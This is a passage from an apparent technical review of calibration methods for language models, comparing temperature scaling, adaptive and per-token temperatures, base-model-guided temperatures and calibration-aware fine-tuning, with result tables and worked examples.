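How much the fitted temperature helped on ARC-Challenge varied a lot between models. For Llama, it removed 44% of the error, about the same as the 42% it removed on new questions from the calibration sources. For Vicuna, it removed more of the error on ARC-Challenge (74%) than on the new questions (58%). It removed less on ARC-Challenge than on the new questions for Mistral (25% against 60%) and OLMo (12% against 57%).

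The classwise errors suggest a reason. Suppose a model's only fault is that it gives its top answer too much probability, by an amount $\delta$. The other three options then get $\delta$ too little between them. The errors on the four options add up to at most $2\delta$, so their average, cw-ECE, is at most $\delta/2$, or half of conf-ECE. Llama is close to this ratio on ARC-Challenge, with an uncorrected cw-ECE of 0.065 and a conf-ECE of 0.121. OLMo's two errors are both 0.133, and Mistral's are 0.110 and 0.132. Overconfidence alone can't push cw-ECE so far above half of conf-ECE, so OLMo and Mistral must have some other fault as well. A likely candidate is a preference for certain answer letters, which no temperature can remove. After scaling, OLMo's cw-ECE was still 0.120.

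ARC-Challenge was also easier for the models, whose accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points higher than on the calibration sources. If their logits had stayed the same, they would have needed a lower temperature. The temperature fitted on the calibration sources may therefore have lowered confidence too much on some questions, but not enough to cancel the benefit of scaling.

The temperatures may not have been very good. Xiao and colleagues chose them by minimising calibration error instead of negative log-likelihood. That should give a low conf-ECE on new questions from the same sources, but it was still between 0.060 and 0.113. Jin and colleagues later used log-likelihood on a similar mixture of questions and reduced conf-ECE for the same four models to between 0.022 and 0.059. The earlier search may have minimised cw-ECE, which would fit the results, because cw-ECE was lower for all four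 models than in the later paper. If so, the ARC-Challenge results may understate how well a temperature carries over between similar exams.

### From a few options to 150

A temperature can fail badly when the number of options changes. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested "decision models", which software uses to pick from a list, for instance to route a customer's request to the right handler. They return a probability for every option and write no text. Two of them, Kev-0.8B and Kev-9B, are fine-tuned from Qwen3.5 base models. Their developer fitted their stored temperatures, 2.35 and 2.30, on data with few options. A third, decider-2b, has a stored temperature of 1.30. These decision models are not chat models aligned by RLHF or DPO, but a temperature acts on their logits in the same way.

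Knowing the stored temperatures, Rafe and Das could recover the uncorrected probabilities without running the models again. They also fitted new temperatures on labels from each task, kept separate from the questions they scored. This gives all three errors:

| Model | Test data (number of options) | No temperature | Stored temperature | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | Workflow decisions (2–5) | 0.161 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
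| Kev-0.8B | Social-science tasks (2–6) | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.026 |
| Kev-0.8B | CLINC-150 (150) | 0.090 | 0.254 | 0.087 |
| Kev-9B | Workflow decisions (2–5) | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Kev-9B | Social-science tasks (2–6) | 0.295 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| Kev-9B | CLINC-150 (150) | 0.051 | 0.377 | 0.046 |
| decider-2b | Workflow decisions (2–5) | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| decider-2b | Social-science tasks (2–6) | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.032 |
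| decider-2b | CLINC-150 (150) | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

On tasks with few options, the stored temperatures lowered the calibration error every time, though Kev-9B gained almost nothing on the workflow decisions. On CLINC-150, where the model must work out which of 150 things a user wants, both Kev models were fairly well calibrated without a temperature. The stored temperature multiplied Kev-9B's error by seven, to 0.377, leaving it underconfident. It got 85% of these requests right, but its average confidence was only about 47%.

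A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives its top option 90% and splits the other 10% equally among the rest. At a temperature of 2.3, the top option's probability falls to 72% if there are two options, 58% if there are four, and 13% if there are 150. In the last case, each of the 149 unlikely options gains a little, and together they end up with most of the probability. A real model would usually give most of the remaining 10% to a few similar intents, so the drop would be smaller.

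Error also rose with the number of options across two further datasets. With its stored temperature, Kev-9B had an error of 0.092 on GoEmotions, which has six options, and 0.243 on Banking77, which has 77. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the number of options may not account for the whole increase.

CLINC-150 isn't a clean test of how well decider-2b's temperature carries over, although the result looks like a success. The temperature is much closer to 1, so it changes the model's probabilities less. The developer had also fitted it on data that included 201 of the 800 test items.

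The refitted column also makes calibration look somewhat better than it is. Rafe and Das fitted a separate temperature for each type of question in the workflow decisions and for each of the four tasks in the social-science data. They then pooled the social-science tasks to compute the error, which can hide miscalibration on individual tasks. Measured separately for each task, the decision models' errors after refitting ranged from 0.031 to 0.105, still a large improvement on most of the uncorrected figures.

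### The same confidence on easy and hard tasks

Rafe and Das also tested instruction-tuned chat models, which are closer to the aligned models that usually need calibrating. They read off the probability of each option's label at a temperature of 1, then refitted the temperature for each task as before:

| Model | Workflow decisions | CLINC-150 | Social-science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.244 → 0.064 | 0.058 → 0.034 | 0.409 → 0.071 |
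| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.061 → 0.029 | 0.044 → 0.035 | 0.312 → 0.035 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.112 → 0.045 | 0.055 → 0.053 | 0.292 → 0.026 |

All three models needed little correction on CLINC-150 and a great deal on the social-science tasks, which include predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack. The difference was most extreme for Gemma, which was right on 94% of the CLINC-150 requests but only 58% of the social-science questions, averaged over the four tasks. If all of its calibration error is overconfidence, adding that error to its accuracy gives an average confidence of over 99% on both.

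This is close to the constructed example in which two datasets have the same logits but different accuracy, so no single temperature can work for both. It doesn't prove that the same is true here, because confidences this near to 1 can come from logit gaps of very different sizes. With two options, a logit gap of 7 gives a confidence of 0.999 and a gap of 20 gives one that rounds to 1, but at a temperature of 10 they give 0.67 and 0.88. If Gemma's gaps are much larger on the requests it gets right, a high temperature would make its confidence on those requests noticeably higher than on the ones it gets wrong. Rafe and Das did not try one task's temperature on another for these models.

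Qwen's probabilities were less extreme, but they support the same conclusion. Its average confidence was about 96% on CLINC-150, with 91% accuracy, and about 88% on the social-science tasks, with 57% accuracy. Confidence fell by 8 points on the harder tasks, while accuracy fell by 34. A temperature high enough to correct the model's confidence on the social-science tasks would probably leave it badly underconfident on CLINC-150, especially because the probability there is spread over 150 options.

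### From instructions to exam questions

The most striking failures come from Jin and colleagues, who fitted two temperatures for each of the four models that Xiao's group had used. They fitted one on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, and the other on Alpaca, the collection of instructions and written responses. In both cases they minimised the negative log-likelihood and allowed any temperature from 0.1 to 10. They then applied both temperatures to multiple-choice questions:

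| Model | $T$ from multiple choice | $T$ from Alpaca | conf-ECE, no temperature | conf-ECE, multiple-choice $T$ | conf-ECE, Alpaca $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 2.18 | 0.53 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 1.98 | 1.48 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.44 | 2.00 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

If the model is 80% confident in its answer to a question with two options, the odds are 4 to 1. Llama's multiple-choice temperature lowers them to 1.9 to 1, a confidence of 65%, and its Alpaca temperature raises them to 13.6 to 1, a confidence of 93%. Someone who accepts only answers above 90% would reject this answer with the multiple-choice temperature and accept it with the Alpaca temperature.

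For every model, the temperature fitted on Alpaca was lower than the one fitted on multiple-choice data. For Llama and Vicuna it was below 1, which made these already overconfident models more confident and raised their conf-ECE. Llama answered 66.8% of the questions correctly. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, the Alpaca temperature raised its average confidence from about 85% to about 92%.

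For Mistral, a temperature of 2.00 changed confidence in the right direction but was far too weak, achieving 22% of the improvement from the multiple-choice temperature of 6.44. If the model is 99% confident on a two-option question, a temperature of 2.00 lowers its confidence to 91%, while 6.44 lowers it to 67%.

Two quite different temperatures can calibrate a model about equally well. Changing OLMo's temperature from 1.98 to 1.48 raised its error by only 0.002. The two values may lie on either side of the one that minimises conf-ECE, with the higher leaving the model a little underconfident and the lower a little overconfident. The ratio between two fitted temperatures is therefore a poor guide to how much the error will rise when one replaces the other. A paper that reports only the temperatures leaves out that increase, which is the more important result.

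The classwise error moved in the same direction as conf-ECE for all four models. It rose from 0.093 to 0.129 for Llama and from 0.065 to 0.077 for Vicuna, and it fell from 0.090 to 0.081 for OLMo and from 0.172 to 0.142 for Mistral. A shortage of labels cannot explain the differences between the temperatures either. Jin and colleagues used half of the calibration data to find each temperature, which would be 500 multiple-choice questions or 1,000 Alpaca examples. With that many, chance might move a temperature from 2.2 to 2.0, but it is unlikely to move one to 0.53.

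It is less clear what the Alpaca temperatures measure, because Alpaca contains written responses and no answer letters, and Jin and colleagues do not say what they counted as the right answer when they fitted $T$. Two readings are plausible.

The temperature may have been fitted using the probability of every token in the written responses. It would then apply to a choice among the model's whole vocabulary, which has between 32,000 and 128,256 tokens depending on the model. Many of those choices concern grammar and phrasing, so there is little reason to expect the best temperature for them to transfer to a choice among four letters.

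Alternatively, they may have turned Alpaca into multiple-choice questions, as they did for another baseline, label smoothing. They call that version invalid because the right answer was always A and the wrong options were trivial. Fitting on such easy questions leads to a low temperature, and a bias towards A would not count as an error. This would explain the values for Llama and Vicuna, but it fits the 2.00 for Mistral less well, because a temperature that high requires some confident mistakes even on these questions.

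On either reading, the experiment changes much more than the subject of the questions. It shows that a temperature fitted on the wrong kind of task can shift confidence in the wrong direction, so calibrating on whatever instruction data is at hand is risky. It is weaker evidence that a temperature fitted on one sensible set of exam questions will fail on another. Jin and colleagues rely on the experiment when they argue for calibrating during training instead.

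A better-controlled test of transfer used PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions that call for short written answers. Both have the same format, so only the questions differed. The test compared training methods but did not include temperature scaling.

### What makes two datasets distant

Researchers knew before chat models that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data. According to Rafe and Das's summary, Desai and Durrett reported in 2020 that pretrained transformers are well calibrated in domain and less so out of domain. A temperature fitted on one dataset therefore often has to correct a different error when it is applied to another.

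A change of subject alone seems to do the least damage. A temperature fitted on general, medical and science exams still helped all four models on a new science exam. The large failures came when the number of options or the kind of answer changed, and the chat models' results suggest that a large change in accuracy would also cause large failures if confidence barely changed. For a calibration set, having the same answer format and similar difficulty probably matters more than covering the right topics.

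The ranking is rough, and only comparisons within each paper are safe, because the experiments differ in more than distance. Xiao's group chose temperatures by calibration error and Jin's by log-likelihood. The uncorrected errors also differ, although the models were nominally the same and the questions came from mostly the same sources. Vicuna's was 0.142 in Xiao's paper and 0.058 in Jin's, and Mistral's was 0.201 in Xiao's and 0.335 in Jin's.

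A simple rule suggested by Mattei and Loureiro, forbidding temperatures below 1, would have prevented some of the failures. Llama's error would have been 0.178 instead of 0.251, and Vicuna's 0.058 instead of 0.095. The rule would not have helped the Kev models on CLINC-150, where the temperature was above 1 and lowered confidence too far. Catching that kind of failure requires labelled examples from the target dataset, or at least a calibration set with as many options as the target.

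The distance between datasets does not determine how well a temperature carries over for a particular model. OLMo benefited almost as much from a temperature fitted on Alpaca as from one fitted on multiple-choice questions, yet it gained less than any other model when a temperature fitted on three exam datasets was applied to a fourth.

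## Setting the temperature by task or by input

When a model produces similar logits on two tasks but is right more often on one of them, no single temperature suits both. One remedy is to keep the model's weights and let the temperature vary:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)/T(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T(x)}}$$

Here the temperature $T(x)$ can depend on the task, the question or even the token. For each question, $T(x)$ is still one positive number that divides all the logits, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

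The order of confidence between questions can change, though. Suppose one two-option question has a logit gap of 4 and a temperature of 4, and another has a gap of 3 and a temperature of 1. Before scaling, the model is more confident on the first question (0.98 against 0.95). Scaling lowers its confidence on the first to 0.73 and leaves the second at 0.95. A single temperature never reorders two-option questions. Because a varying temperature can, it can make confidence better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, depending on how it varies.

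With enough labels for a task, one can fit a temperature on them. Without labels, one needs another indication of how accurate the model will be. Existing methods use the model's internal features or the base model's probabilities.

### Learning from several domains

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature for an image classifier on pooled images from 76 domains. A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as the scans from one hospital. The classifier looked well calibrated on the pooled data but was much less so on individual domains.

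Their method needs labelled data from several domains and has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature $\hat T_k$ on each domain $k$.
2. Run the classifier on every image and record its features $\Psi(x)$, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Then find the weights $\theta$ that best predict each image's domain temperature from its features:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_i \bigl(\langle \Psi(x_{i,k}), \theta\rangle - \hat T_k\bigr)^2$$

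3. For a new image, compute $T(x) = \langle \Psi(x), \hat\theta\rangle$ and divide the logits by it.

The new image needs no label, and the user doesn't have to know its domain. The formula doesn't guarantee a positive temperature, so an implementation should set a lower limit above zero.

The results below are for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on domains not used for calibration. Each figure is the average of the errors on the separate domains.

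| Dataset | No temperature | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| WILDS-RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The gain was large on the cell images, even though the calibration data came from only four domains. It was modest on the other two datasets. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when a new domain resembles the known ones or a mixture of them. More flexible regression models did no better than the linear one.

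### Predicting a task's temperature from its prompts

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models. It replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and averages the network's predictions over each task, so every question in a task gets the same temperature.

To calibrate a new task, one needs a collection of its prompts but none of the answers. The language model turns each prompt $x_n$ into a list of features $\phi(x_n)$. The small network $\psi$ turns those features into a positive number, and the average over all $N$ prompts is the task's temperature:

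$$\hat T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr)$$

Training the small network does require labels, from many other tasks. At each step the algorithm picks a task at random, draws a batch of its questions, averages the predictions into one temperature and computes the negative log-likelihood of the right answers at that temperature. It then adjusts the small network and leaves the language model alone. Over $K$ tasks the loss is

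$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\sum_{n}\ln p\bigl(y_{k,n}\mid x_{k,n};\hat T_k\bigr) + \lambda \ln p_0(\hat T_k)\Bigr)$$

where $p_0$ is a gamma distribution that peaks at 1 and so discourages extreme temperatures. Its weight $\lambda$ was only 0.01 in the main experiments.

Multi-domain temperature scaling minimises the squared error of the temperature. Thermometer minimises the loss that results from using the temperature, which is a better target because a temperature error of 0.5 can matter a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another. Thermometer also benefited from the flexibility of its neural network, which had an average error of 0.078 on MMLU, against 0.102 for a linear version.

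For MMLU and 23 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, Shen and colleagues tested on each task in turn after training on all the others. A third benchmark, MRQA, asks for free-form answers, so they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "Yes" or "No". They trained on six MRQA datasets and tested on six others. The models were LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters.

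| Model and benchmark | No temperature | One temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature fitted on the task's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

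On MMLU, Thermometer lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's calibration error in all 57 subjects. It also closed 72% of the gap between a fixed temperature and the best case, a temperature fitted on the subject's own labels. However, most of the total improvement came from the fixed temperature, which alone cut the error from 0.260 to 0.119. A fixed temperature usually carries over fairly well between tasks that share a format, as the MMLU subjects do.

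BIG-bench is the harder test because its tasks differ more. Thermometer did no better there than the fixed temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat, but it beat the fixed temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks for FLAN-T5-XL. The number of training tasks doesn't by itself explain this difference. Thermometer improves as that number grows, but both models had the same 22 tasks to learn from. FLAN-T5-XL's features may predict its accuracy better than LLaMA-2-Chat's features predict its own.

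Thermometer slows the language model by only about 0.5%, and temperatures predicted from LLaMA-2-Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. On MMLU, however, it beat ordinary temperature scaling only when the new subject had fewer than about 30 labelled questions. Someone who can label 30 or more questions from the target task may as well fit a temperature directly.

Averaging also requires the prompts to be sorted by task. A chat service that averaged over all its users' prompts would have one temperature for every task, which is the original problem. Predicting a temperature for each prompt would avoid the sorting, but when Shen and colleagues tried this, calibration was slightly and consistently worse. A prediction from a single prompt is noisy, and averaging removes much of the noise.

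### One temperature per token

A single temperature works especially poorly for written answers. Most tokens in a sentence concern grammar and phrasing, and only a few convey facts. A temperature fitted on all of them mainly reflects the grammar and phrasing tokens, so it may do little to correct overconfidence in the factual ones. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a method that predicts a temperature for every token.

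They add one transformer layer $c_\theta$ to the finished model. At each position $t$ it reads the model's last hidden states and produces a number, which gives the temperature

$$T_t = e^{-c_\theta(h_t)}$$

The exponential keeps the temperature positive. All candidate tokens at a position share the same temperature, so their ranking doesn't change. The language model's weights also stay fixed, unlike in methods that use per-token temperatures inside a fine-tuning loss.

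The layer learns from Alpaca GPT-4, a general collection of instructions with written responses. Its loss depends on whether the model's top token matches the token $y$ in the response:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\ln p_y & \text{if the top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\ln p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The loss rewards confidence in the top token when that token is right, and pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution when it is wrong.

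Xie and colleagues chose this loss because maximizing ordinary log-likelihood can increase confidence in a wrong token. Suppose the top token is wrong and has a probability of 30%, the right token has 25%, and thousands of others share the rest. Lowering the temperature can increase the log-likelihood by making the right token more probable, but it also makes the top token more probable.

The value of $\alpha$ matters a good deal. Suppose that in some context the top token is right with probability $a$, and that the extra layer could choose the probabilities freely. With a large vocabulary, the loss is then lowest when the top token's odds are

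$$\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the first factor is 1 and the model's confidence matches its accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the loss multiplies the odds by nine, so the best confidence for a token that is right 80% of the time is 97%. At $\alpha = 0.6$ it is 73%. These figures are only a guide, because a temperature can't set the probabilities freely, but they fit the experiments. For LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the calibration error from 0.197 to 0.125. Raising it to 0.6 lowered the error to 0.113, but calibration on TriviaQA began to worsen, so Xie and colleagues kept 0.5.

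They tested the method on MMLU and on two sets of questions with written answers, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They measured confidence in a written answer as the average probability of its tokens. The single temperature in the table comes from the same Alpaca data.

| Model | Test data | No temperature | Single temperature | Per-token temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
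| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
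| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

Xie and colleagues summarise the gain as 10–50% over the next best method. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, calibration error was 46% to 60% lower than with the next best method for all three models. Results on TriviaQA were less consistent. For Qwen, vector scaling did marginally better (0.252). For the 13B LLaMA model, calibration error barely changed, and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness) worsened from 0.185 with a single temperature to 0.200.

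The single temperature is a weak baseline here because it was fitted on written responses, which are a poor guide to exam questions. Shen and colleagues fitted a fixed temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on other MMLU subjects and got an average error of 0.119, about the same as the 0.125 Xie and colleagues got with per-token temperatures. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and Xie and colleagues pooled all the subjects before computing the error, which usually gives a lower figure than averaging over subjects. For exam questions, then, one temperature fitted on similar questions may do as well as a separate one for every token, though the per-token method needs no exam questions.

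It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the temperature. On MMLU, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B had an error of 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.226 with per-token temperatures trained on ordinary log-likelihood. Changing the loss reduced the error much further, to 0.125. Xie and colleagues report no test of a single temperature fitted with their loss, which would show whether the per-token predictions are needed.

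### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Base models are often better calibrated than the aligned models built from them, so the base model's probabilities can stand in for labels. He and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the aligned model's probabilities as close as possible to those of its base model:

$$\min_T \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

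where $p_T$ is the aligned model's distribution over the answer letters at temperature $T$. Apart from a constant, each term equals $-\sum_j p^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\ln p_{i,j}(T)$. This is the usual temperature-scaling loss with the base model's probabilities in place of the right answer.

The loss contains no labels, but the procedure still requires some, because a base model needs worked examples with answers in its prompt. He et al. used five labelled questions per task. They arranged the five in all 120 possible orders and recorded both models' predictions for the last question in each order, with the other four as examples.

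Five labels are far too few for ordinary temperature scaling. A model with 80% accuracy has a 33% chance of getting all five questions right, in which case the fitted temperature falls towards zero. The base model's probabilities carry more information than five right-or-wrong labels. If the base model gives an answer letter a probability of 70%, the aligned model has a specific target, even though one question isn't enough to tell how often such answers are correct.

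Of the methods He and colleagues tested on Llama-2-Chat 70B, this was the only one that improved calibration on all their tasks. Ordinary temperature scaling on the five labels worsened calibration on some, including OpenBookQA. A constant temperature of 2.5, which Kadavath and colleagues had proposed, also performed well, but the best temperature varied too much between tasks for it to be ideal.

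Fitting the temperature requires access to the base model, which rules the method out for most commercial models, since their developers rarely release one. Once fitted, the temperature works without the base model. The base model must also be well calibrated on the task in question, and He and colleagues caution that not all base models are.

Even a well-calibrated base model can give the wrong temperature if the two models often choose different answers. With two options, the condition for the best temperature is

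$$\sum_i g_i\, b_i = \sum_i g_i\,\sigma(g_i/T)$$

where $g_i$ is the aligned model's logit gap and $b_i$ is the base model's probability for the aligned model's answer. In ordinary temperature scaling, the place of $b_i$ belongs to a 1 or a 0 for right or wrong. The borrowed temperature is therefore correct only if $b_i$ matches the aligned model's accuracy on average, with each question weighted by its gap. Where the models disagree, $b_i$ is below 0.5, so every disagreement counts as an answer that is probably wrong.

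Suppose there are 100 questions with two options. The base model is 80% confident on all of them and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The aligned model has a logit gap of 4 on every question. The two models agree on 80 questions and are right on 72 of those. On the other 20, the aligned model is right 12 times and the base model 8 times. The aligned model's accuracy is therefore 84%. The average of $b_i$ is 0.68, because $b_i$ is 0.8 on the 80 agreements and 0.2 on the 20 disagreements.

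| How the temperature is chosen | $T$ | Confidence | conf-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Base model, all questions | 5.31 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Base model, only questions where the two agree | 2.89 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Labels | 2.41 | 0.84 | 0 |

Using the base model's confidence on all questions makes an overconfident model underconfident and slightly increases the error. Leaving out the questions on which the two models disagree removes most of the error. The rest arises because the base model is 80% confident on the questions where they agree but right on 90% of them. Luo and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison also suggests treating the two groups of questions differently, since a temperature can lower excess confidence but cannot change which answer the model chooses.

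Fitting the temperature only on questions where the two models agree does not calibrate the aligned model on those where they disagree. In the example, the aligned model ends up 80% confident on every question, although it is right on 90% of the agreements and 60% of the disagreements. Those two groups would need temperatures of 1.82 and 9.87. Knowing whether the models agree would therefore help in setting the temperature, but it would require running the base model alongside the aligned one even after fitting.

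### Targets that no temperature can reach

Finding the right temperature is the main obstacle when only confidence in the top answer matters. Temperature scaling is more limited when every option's probability matters, because it cannot change how the model ranks the options. If 54% of people in a survey choose A and 34% choose B, but the model ranks B above A, no temperature will reproduce the survey results.

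Two papers from 2026 tested how much this matters by choosing the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight. Both asked models to match a known distribution, which gives each prompt its own meaningful target. The same test makes little sense for correctness, because with two options the best temperature in hindsight is close to zero for every right answer and infinite for every wrong one, so it would only show which answers were right.

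Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models for random numbers from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean. They fine-tuned each model in two ways, once on the exact probabilities of the next token and once on numbers drawn from the target distribution. They then tested the models on 12 kinds of distribution that had not appeared in training. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the model's numbers would have to shift to match the target, and divided it by the target's spread.

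The comparison used the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and kept the best temperature for each prompt. For 10 of the 12 models, both fine-tuned versions still had a lower distance. The exceptions were the two smallest, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B.

| Model | Best temperature per prompt | Fine-tuned on probabilities | Fine-tuned on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
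| Gemma-3-1B | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.429 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |

Some of the differences are small. Qwen3-14B's confidence intervals overlap, and the first column is a median over prompts while the other two are medians over kinds of distribution. But the comparison favours temperature because it ignores invalid output. The temperature chosen in hindsight was most often 3, at which no model produced a valid number more than 30% of the time. In open-ended generation, a high temperature also shifts probability to nonsensical tokens, which cannot happen when the choice is among four letters.

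Unlike setting a temperature, fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to solve problems. On a set of 100 arithmetic word problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 62% to 2% or 3%, depending on the version, while Qwen3-14B's rose slightly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have caused the drop.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, aiming to match the model's probabilities to the shares of respondents who chose each option. Wasserstein distance also suits this task, since the options usually form a scale and a neighbouring option is a smaller mistake than a distant one. Without correction, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct had a mean distance of 0.22. One temperature for all the questions lowered it to 0.17, and a separate temperature for each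 question, chosen using the true shares, lowered it to 0.11.

Fine-tuning on 70% of the questions gave a distance of 0.12 on those questions and 0.13 on the held-out questions. Jo describes this as beating temperature scaling, but it beat only the single temperature, not the per-question temperatures. Setting a temperature for each question requires that question's survey results, and with those results the model's estimate is unnecessary. The fine-tuned model came almost as close as the per-question temperatures on questions whose results it had never seen. The evidence is limited to one small model and one kind of survey.

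## Fine-tuning on answers, corrected targets and rewards

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can lower confidence on one kind of question but not another, without anyone having to choose a temperature for each. Jo's fine-tuned survey model came close to matching the best per-question temperatures on questions it had never seen. For questions with right answers, a developer can train the model on the answers, on probabilities corrected to match its past accuracy, or on a reward that depends on its stated confidence.

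### Training on the answer letter

Xiao and colleagues call their method calibration-aware fine-tuning, or CFT. It takes a finished aligned model and trains it on multiple-choice questions, computing the loss on the answer letter alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFT}} = -\ln \pi(y\mid x)$$

Temperature scaling minimises the same quantity, but it can only adjust one number.

The derivative of this loss shows why it affects confidence. For each option's logit, the derivative is the option's probability, minus 1 if the option is right. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 of them right. Each of the 30 mistakes pushes the top logit down with a force of 0.95, and each of the 70 right answers pushes it up with 0.05. The net downward push is $28.5 - 3.5 = 25$, or 0.25 per question, which equals the model's confidence minus its accuracy.

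The same calculation applies to any group of questions the network can distinguish. If the model is equally confident on chemistry and law but right more often on chemistry, training lowers its confidence more on law, which no single temperature can do. But after enough passes through the data, the network can recognise individual questions. Each question then becomes its own group, with a known answer, and the loss pushes confidence in that answer towards 1. CFT therefore has to stop early or change the model slowly.

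Xiao and colleagues trained their four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They updated only a small set of added weights, in five passes over the questions at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. They tested on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge. The table gives conf-ECE for CFT, temperature scaling, and RCFT, a variant with more terms in its loss.

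| Model | Same sources: temperature | CFT | RCFT | ARC-Challenge: temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

On the calibration sources, CFT had a lower conf-ECE than temperature scaling for every model. For Llama, it reduced the error from 0.195 without correction to 0.024. But this experiment used poor temperatures. Jin and colleagues later fitted temperatures on similar questions and got errors about as low as CFT's. Classwise error here was lower after temperature scaling (0.034 to 0.049) than after CFT (0.058 to 0.080).

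The ARC-Challenge results matter more, since a method that changes the weights ought to transfer better. CFT was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna. OLMo is the most informative case, because temperature scaling could not remove its apparent preference for certain letters. CFT reduced OLMo's classwise error on ARC-Challenge from 0.133 to 0.064. Training can remove a letter preference because it can lower one letter's logit relative to the others.

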